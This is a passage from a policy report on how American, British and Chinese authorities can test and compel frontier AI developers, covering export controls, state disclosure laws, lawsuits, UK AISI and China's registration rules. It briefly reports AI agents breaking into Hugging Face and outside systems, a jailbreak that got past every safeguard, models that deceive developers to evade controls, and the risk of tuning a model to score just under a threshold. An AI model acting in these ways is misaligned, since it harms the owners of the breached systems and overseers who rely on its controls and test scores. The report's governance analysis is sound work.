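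| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Reports, documents and testimony | For an order, a deceptive or unfair business practice | An end to the practice, occasionally deletion of a model |

Export control is the most powerful of these. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. Officials don't need a test result to justify the requirement, and Congress exempted their decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review. This power was the basis for the June 2026 directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 away from their users.

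But export control law is a poor fit for many of the risks. It doesn't stop an American criminal from using an American model within the United States. It also largely exempts published technology, so a developer that publishes its weights is less constrained by it than one that keeps them secret. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

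The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders, and demand information about industries that matter for defence. An administration can use it to get a developer's test results, but it would be an awkward basis for making the developer withdraw a model, because its purpose is to get things produced. Its main powers expire unless Congress renews them, so anyone planning to rely on them should check that they are in force.

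The FTC can demand reports from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such demands to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. Before it can order a company to change or delete a product, it has to show that the company misled consumers about something important, or that a practice is likely to cause them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms built with its users' pictures. The FTC could conceivably order a developer to delete a frontier model, but a developer that openly warns that its model is good at hacking hasn't deceived anyone about that ability.

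Federal criminal law also applies when a model breaks into a computer, but it generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a developer whose agent broke into a website without being told to. The law firm Ropes & Gray says companies' possible liability for their agents' conduct is getting more attention, even though the Supreme Court read the main statute narrowly in 2021.

### The 2023 reporting rule

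President Biden used these laws most directly to find out about frontier models. His executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do harm.

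The order let Commerce demand information but gave it no power to delay a model's release, even if the model had done alarmingly well in a hacking test. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. Technology groups threatened to challenge Biden's order, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the courts never decided whether a law about defence production could be used to require regular reports on commercial AI models.

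After the revocation, the government depended on voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would join OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated earlier agreements, in giving it unreleased models to test. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, and concludes that every major American frontier lab was taking part. Meta was not, however, and Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that the White House was still urging it to join seven weeks later. A reporting duty would have covered Meta without its agreement, but a new president can easily remove a duty that rests on an executive order, as happened with the 2023 rule.

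### The order of 2 June 2026

Mythos led the administration to support testing AI models, but not to require it. Some officials wanted mandatory tests, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that the president rejected in May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30 days.

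Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" that the government helps to choose, such as operators of critical infrastructure. This period ends when the first of those partners gets the model, which could be well before the public does, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

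The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the scheme. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their model will qualify, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

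The Federation recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and can read classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Adding them would be a real improvement and wouldn't require the NSA to publish anything useful to attackers. But several of the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers.

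The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note that the order contains no penalty for companies that choose not to participate. They add that such companies might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They also see some continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from developers to test their models before release.

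A less conspicuous clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and it may matter more than the refusal to license. Those powers include export control, which the administration used against Anthropic ten days after the order. A developer that voluntarily hands over a model may therefore be giving the government evidence for a compulsory measure. The order requires terms on how officials may use what they receive, and a developer would want to know whether those terms stop the NSA from passing a finding to the Commerce Department. It would be better for public safety if the terms allowed this, but a developer that expected its cooperation to lead to an export ban would have a good reason not to share its model.

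### The August framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that they had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day the administration met AI companies to go through it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework.

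Some of the framework's contents leaked. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told the magazine that neither term was clearly defined. The administration also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes it more likely that the version tested is the one customers get, but it also means that testers would find a serious problem when the company has already planned the launch, and the framework gives the government no power to delay it.

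On 9 September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework and make the process for developing it transparent (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to defend, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. It is harder to see how an enemy could exploit a description of how to submit a model, how long the review takes and who sees the results. The White House had still not published the framework the day after the letter, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

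Outsiders can therefore judge the scheme mainly by what happened to particular models. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. All this happened before the framework was complete. No statute obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products to an export order. Ropes & Gray expected the voluntary scheme to gradually become a standard that companies felt bound to meet, and the threat of export control probably sped this up.

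On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The companies could learn a good deal this way, but the accord creates no legal requirement, and the four layers don't include giving the auditor's reports to a public authority. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The FTC could perhaps bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to have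 the promised audits but didn't, which would give the accord a little legal force.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

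| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
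| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Who can sue over violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

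All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them in detail and finds that, until the audits begin, a company already complying with the other two would need only modest changes to comply with the Illinois law.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In Illinois it covers theft of the weights or loss of control over a model, if somebody dies or is injured in either case, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there were no reports of injuries. A similar break-in might not have to be reported under the Illinois law unless the deception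 clause applied.

The law deals better with the risks of developers using their own models internally. Large developers must send the Illinois emergency agency a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, and California imposes a similar duty. Officials could learn about a model from these summaries months before its release. In the EU, the exemption for research and testing may leave the AI Office without authority over the model during that period.

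An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including with its own framework, and will assess its internal controls. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, unredacted, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit doesn't test the model's abilities, so a developer could get a good report by faithfully following a weak framework.

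New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The same bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the closest thing in American law to a rule triggered by a model's danger. The final RAISE Act, like the other two laws, lets the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its disclosure duties or its own framework, but not simply because a model is dangerous.

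### Where the reports go

In California, an emergency management office receives the incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. SB 53 allows the office to pass reports to other state agencies but doesn't require it to. In New York, the financial regulator receives the reports and the attorney general again enforces the law. These offices may be well placed to receive warnings when officials have to protect the public quickly, but they are less suited to deciding whether a company broke the law. A report can't lead to a case unless someone forwards it to the attorney general.

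Illinois avoids this problem for incidents by sending each report to the attorney general as well. For audits, however, the developer sends both offices a redacted copy of the report and keeps the full version, so the attorney general might have to investigate or sue to see redacted evidence that would justify a lawsuit. It would be easy to amend the law to give the attorney general the full report in confidence.

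No enforcement action under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, and the other two laws had not yet taken effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute illustrates the weakness of a law that enforces a company's own document, since the company can argue for the reading that suits it. An attorney general who wanted to contest that reading would need staff who understood the tests, and none of the three laws creates a public body to examine models.

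### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national standard. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. A statement from the privacy group EPIC, *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), dismissed the framework as offering little protection. Congress had not passed a law overriding the three state laws by early December.

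The three states have largely copied each other's frontier AI laws. Companies have a fair complaint about having to satisfy up to fifty different regulators, but this similarity makes the problem smaller for frontier models. Two law firm analyses, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), conclude that the laws already amount to a national standard in practice. A developer is unlikely to publish one safety framework for California and another for the rest of the country.

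What replaces the state laws matters more than whether Congress overrides them. OpenAI has proposed writing the state requirements into federal law before barring states from going further, and also strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would keep the present duties and might put a capable tester closer to the authority that enforces them. An override without federal duties would remove the only American laws written to make frontier developers disclose their safety practices. Illinois has prepared for a milder outcome by letting its emergency agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own rules if the agency finds the standards substantially equivalent.

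### Courts

A lawsuit can give someone the power both to learn what a developer's model can do and to compel the developer to change it. If the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. A judge can punish a company that refuses. At the end, the court can award damages or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it.

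Plaintiffs can use discovery to obtain an AI company's internal data. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts inspected training data on secured computers, and a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Federal procedure also allows a party to inspect and test items that the other side controls, so a plaintiff could ask a judge for access to a model. But discovery covers only what is relevant to the legal claims, and courts often keep commercially sensitive material confidential. Plaintiffs might therefore learn something important about a model and not be free to tell a regulator.

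On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also pending.

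These cases are about injuries to users, not hacking or biological weapons, and a victory would probably change how ChatGPT treats vulnerable people more than what the underlying model can do. They could still uncover information that regulators lack. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the states have to find out what its staff knew about the risks and when. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had to rely on what it could obtain, but an attorney general with a relevant claim could demand the warnings themselves and question the executives who received them.

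Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a far more ambitious suit in San Francisco on 12 November. They want the court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

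The plaintiffs first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under its main unfair-competition law to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted staff time spent countering a harmful practice as a loss, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge to stop an industry's research will be much harder. The leaders' warnings show that they take the danger seriously but don't establish what any particular model can do, and the companies will say that legislators should decide whether to halt development. The judge would also have to define which models were too advanced and find somebody able to check that five companies had stopped training them.

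Even if the nonprofits lose, they may obtain useful documents, provided the case reaches discovery. That could take a year or more, and the companies may have released several new models by then. Courts are therefore better at establishing what a developer knew about an old model than at preventing the release of a new one.

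## Finding who can compel: the United Kingdom and China

Britain has one of the best testers of frontier models, UK AISI, but no law that lets anyone order a developer to act on its findings. In China, a regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but its tests mostly concern political and other unlawful content. These are the two best-known institutions, but there are also British regulators with real power over deployers, and Chinese laboratories that study severe risks but have no power to compel anyone.

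### What UK AISI obtains by agreement

UK AISI is a unit of central government, but no act of Parliament created it or gives it powers. It examines models because developers let it. In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave it three jobs: to understand what advanced models can do, to help developers strengthen security and alignment before release, and to supply evidence for government policy.

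The second job can change a model directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the institute's testers found several ways past the model's own refusals. A separate monitor caught most of the resulting output, but one technique got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was patching this weakness, and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. The institute prompted a repair without any legal power, but OpenAI released the model before the repair was finished. An authority with the power to delay a release could have asked whether that was acceptable.

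Anthropic described a larger change in September 2025. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak that the company's detection methods missed, and the company said it had restructured its safeguards rather than only fixing that vulnerability.

Both accounts come from the developers, who naturally prefer to describe the weaknesses they fixed. Outsiders can't tell how many findings a company disputed, postponed or ignored. In 2024 the Commons science committee wanted to know whether the institute had requested changes to improve safety, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was also worried by reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

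UK AISI could answer much of this without helping attackers. For each model, it could publish how many serious weaknesses it had reported, how many the developer had fixed by release, and how many remained. Some developers would dislike the last number being public. That is probably the best reason to publish it, but UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it might not.

### Influence through the cyber agency and the prime minister

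UK AISI's findings could also have an effect through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on protecting their computers. In September Narayan said that ministers, with evidence from UK AISI, would consider stronger protections against autonomous AI in the NCSC's technical guidance, in a future statutory code of practice and in the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to check the security of essential services.

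A finding about an American model could therefore lead to a binding demand on a British electricity company. This is a reasonable way to protect the country, since better defences work against both stolen and licensed models. But the company that might be attacked has to pay for the protection, and the developer has no new duty.

The institute also has unusually good access to the prime minister. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety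 methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

Burnham had the letter published the next day. That weekend he also questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research and the pace of progress (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He asked AI companies to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by the institute, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Few technical bodies can bring their concerns to a developer's chief executive so quickly, but the chief executive can still release the model after hearing them from a prime minister. Narayan had made a similar appeal in October, when he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences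 against growing AI risks*, 2026).

### The British law that has not arrived

In July 2024 the new Labour government set out its plans for Parliament in the King's Speech, including a promise to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he intended to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill.

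On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He proposed looking again at the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, but did not propose a law on frontier models.

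That bill mainly concerns organisations that hackers attack. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends those rules to data centres and IT contractors, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October the government tabled the amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith reads the amendment as permission to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

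These descriptions are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and broad wording. Ministers will set the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers in an act, and the government has promised to consult industry first. On Smith's reading, Britain would gain the power to demand information and perhaps to test models, but not to withdraw them. At the end of November the government still spoke of the bill as something it would pass, so none of this was law yet.

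The November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any right to access models or any power to restrict or halt their deployment. It recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the central demand, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The prime minister and the foreign intelligence service, MI6, had warned about AI during the preceding week (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

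Reynolds has a point that if testing before release were compulsory, a developer could sell its model elsewhere first and leave British companies waiting, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. But the EU's experience with Mythos gives him mixed support, because Anthropic supplied ENISA only after Brussels had gained its powers. And voluntary cooperation didn't secure Britain's access to new models in September.

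His argument is also much weaker against some of the committee's other proposals. A duty to report serious incidents, or protection for employees who speak out, would cost a developer little compared with what it earns from British sales. The government could pass both and leave compulsory testing to international negotiation. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. Such an agreement would answer Reynolds's objection if the United States and China both joined it.

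### What British regulators can do now

Several existing regulators could act against a deployer without any new law:

| Regulator | Whom it can reach | Trigger | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | Anyone handling personal data | A breach of data protection law | An end to the processing; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Online services under the Online Safety Act | Failure to deal with illegal content or protect children | Changes to the service; fines up to 10% of global revenue; blocking, through a court |
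| Financial Conduct Authority | Authorised financial firms | A breach of its rules, or a risk to consumers or markets | Limits on the firm's business |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Makers and suppliers of medical devices, including software | An unsafe or non-compliant device | Withdrawal or recall |

The Financial Conduct Authority could tell a bank to stop using a model for decisions about customers, and the bank would probably do so the same day. But each regulator can act only on problems in its own field. If UK AISI found that a model could take over company networks, the data protection regulator could not act on the finding unless somebody's handling of personal data broke the law. The first two regulators could also act against a developer that offers its own chatbot in Britain, but only for failures in their fields.

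The law has gaps even within individual regulators' fields. Online safety law does not cover some AI chatbots, so the government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. Because regulation is fragmented, four regulators may each need the same technical finding about a frontier model used in banks, hospitals and chat apps, and none of them has UK AISI's access.

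### How China registers generative AI services

The main Chinese rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers most general chatbots.

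The provider does the first round of testing, itself or through a contractor. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the case goes to the national level. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials reviewed training data and tested models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. Companies that only build a product on a registered model go through a lighter procedure. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services under the full procedure.

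*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what providers should test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes calls to overthrow the state, terrorism and pornography. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

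The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It then draws at least 300 questions from another bank that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This last test is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything that mentions politics.

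These thresholds suit a regulator worried about what millions of ordinary users will read, but they would be a poor way to control a dangerous capability. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and in principle one of those answers could be a working attack program. The tests also examine the service only with its filters on. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks.

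If the CAC refuses a filing, the provider can't lawfully launch the service. After launch, officials can inspect it and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order corrections, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, mostly for failings such as missing registration or offering tools that make fake nude images.

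The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore run a powerful model internally, or sell one only to foreigners, without this assessment. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, the CAC can suspend the company's chatbot but can't recall the copies. The strongest Chinese models are often released this way, so the registration system doesn't control them in the form that spreads furthest.

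### Who studies severe risks in China

Chinese researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, mostly outside the CAC. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are too old to describe current models, but they show that China has had people able to do this work since at least 2025.

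The laboratory wrote the framework behind those tests with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, also runs safety benchmarks. The ministry helped issue the 2023 measures, so the academy's findings can reach a regulator more directly than the others'.

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies that appeared in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It therefore differs from UK AISI, which has its own large testing staff.

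The regulators know about severe risks. In September 2025 a standards committee and China's national computer emergency centre, working under the CAC's guidance, published version 2.0 of an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that covers loss of control and help with weapons. But the framework is voluntary, and no published rule requires the Shanghai laboratory to send an alarming result to the CAC or the CAC to act on one. Officials may well handle both informally. Outside the Chinese government, it is as hard to find out what happens to such a result as to find out which of UK AISI's findings a developer has ignored.

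The Chinese state can also do more to a company than the formal rules provide for. In November 2020 the authorities summoned the leaders of Ant Group, a payments company, and then stopped its stock-market launch two days before trading was due to begin. If officials became seriously worried about a domestic model, the wording of the 2023 measures would hardly stop them from acting, but they might not become worried in time.

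### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

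The draft would give a second authority power over models, when they are exported. Much as in American export control, it would apply according to the type of technology, so officials would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. It could also give officials information. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

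It has large gaps as a safety measure, because a foreign criminal could still use a Chinese model through its public interface and could keep using weights that are already online. It would work better at stopping companies from moving valuable technology abroad. In 2020, China added content-recommendation algorithms to its export list while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

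### The same capability at home and abroad

Suppose testing showed that a new model could take over an ordinary company's network without human help. What Britain and China could learn and do would depend on who had developed the model and whether its weights were public:

| The model | What Britain would learn | What Britain could order | What China would learn | What China could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
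| Domestic, closed | What the developer lets UK AISI test | Action against deployers that break other laws; possibly export licensing | Content tests for a public service, and more on inspection | Correction or suspension of the service; export licensing under the draft |
| Foreign, closed | The same, if the developer's government doesn't object | Action against deployers in Britain | What its researchers can find through the public interface, and what others publish | Blocking of the service in China |
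| Foreign, open weights | Whatever UK AISI can find, without asking anyone | Action against deployers in Britain | Whatever its laboratories can find | Refusal or suspension of public services built on it |

The case could arise with a developer based in Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to the American company Alphabet. UK AISI might well find the hacking ability before release. Ministers would then have to persuade the company to act. If it refused, they could try to add the model's weights to Britain's export controls by order, as they did with some quantum and chipmaking technology in 2024, but that would not stop anyone from using the model inside Britain. They also have powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only when an emergency is happening or about to happen, and a worrying test result alone would probably not be enough.

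In China, by contrast, a domestic developer would have little chance of resisting once the authorities had decided that the model was too dangerous. But the registration tests might miss the ability, and the 2023 measures would not require the developer to look for it. If the developer published the weights before anyone noticed, it would be too late for the state to contain the model by compelling the company to act.

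The United Kingdom and China differ less in their power over foreign models. Neither can order an American developer to change a closed model for the rest of the world. China can more easily block the model at home, but that doesn't stop an attacker who uses it from elsewhere. If a model's weights are open, both states can learn a great deal about it without permission, as UK AISI did with the Chinese model Kimi K3, but neither can get the weights back.

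## Reaching cloud providers and deployers

An authority may have reason to act on someone other than the developer. The developer may be abroad and outside the authority's jurisdiction. It may have published the model's weights, in which case changing its own copy would leave every other copy unchanged. Or the harm may come from a single use, such as a bank letting the model decide who gets a loan. An order to the developer would then affect thousands of customers because of a fault at one bank. The model still has to run on somebody's computers, and the companies that run or use it may be easier to reach.

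| Company | What it normally knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that rents out chips | Who pays, how many chips they use and when | The customer's work on its machines |
| Cloud provider that also sells access to a developer's model | The same, plus the results of any tests it runs on the model | Sales of the model through its own service |
| Deployer | What it uses the model for, and the failures it notices | Its own use |
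| Website that distributes weights | Which files it offers and how often people download them | Downloads from that site |

### What cloud providers can see and do

A cloud provider bills its customers, so it knows which chips they rent, how many and for how long. It also has each customer's name, payment details and network addresses, though the real user may be hiding behind a reseller or a shell company. It can often guess what kind of work the machines are doing from the electricity they draw and the data that moves between them. Training a large model keeps thousands of connected chips busy day and night for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours. Guessing is getting harder, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which resembles ordinary use.

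A cloud provider normally can't see what a customer's work is for or what the resulting model can do. Customers encrypt their data, and contracts usually restrict the provider from looking at it. A provider that ignored those terms would soon lose customers such as banks and hospitals.

A provider's records can help confirm a report about how a customer uses its services, but may not reveal that use on their own. In 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft already had the billing records, but journalists uncovered what the storage was for. Microsoft said it then reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files. It found support for parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and cut off the unit's access to some services.

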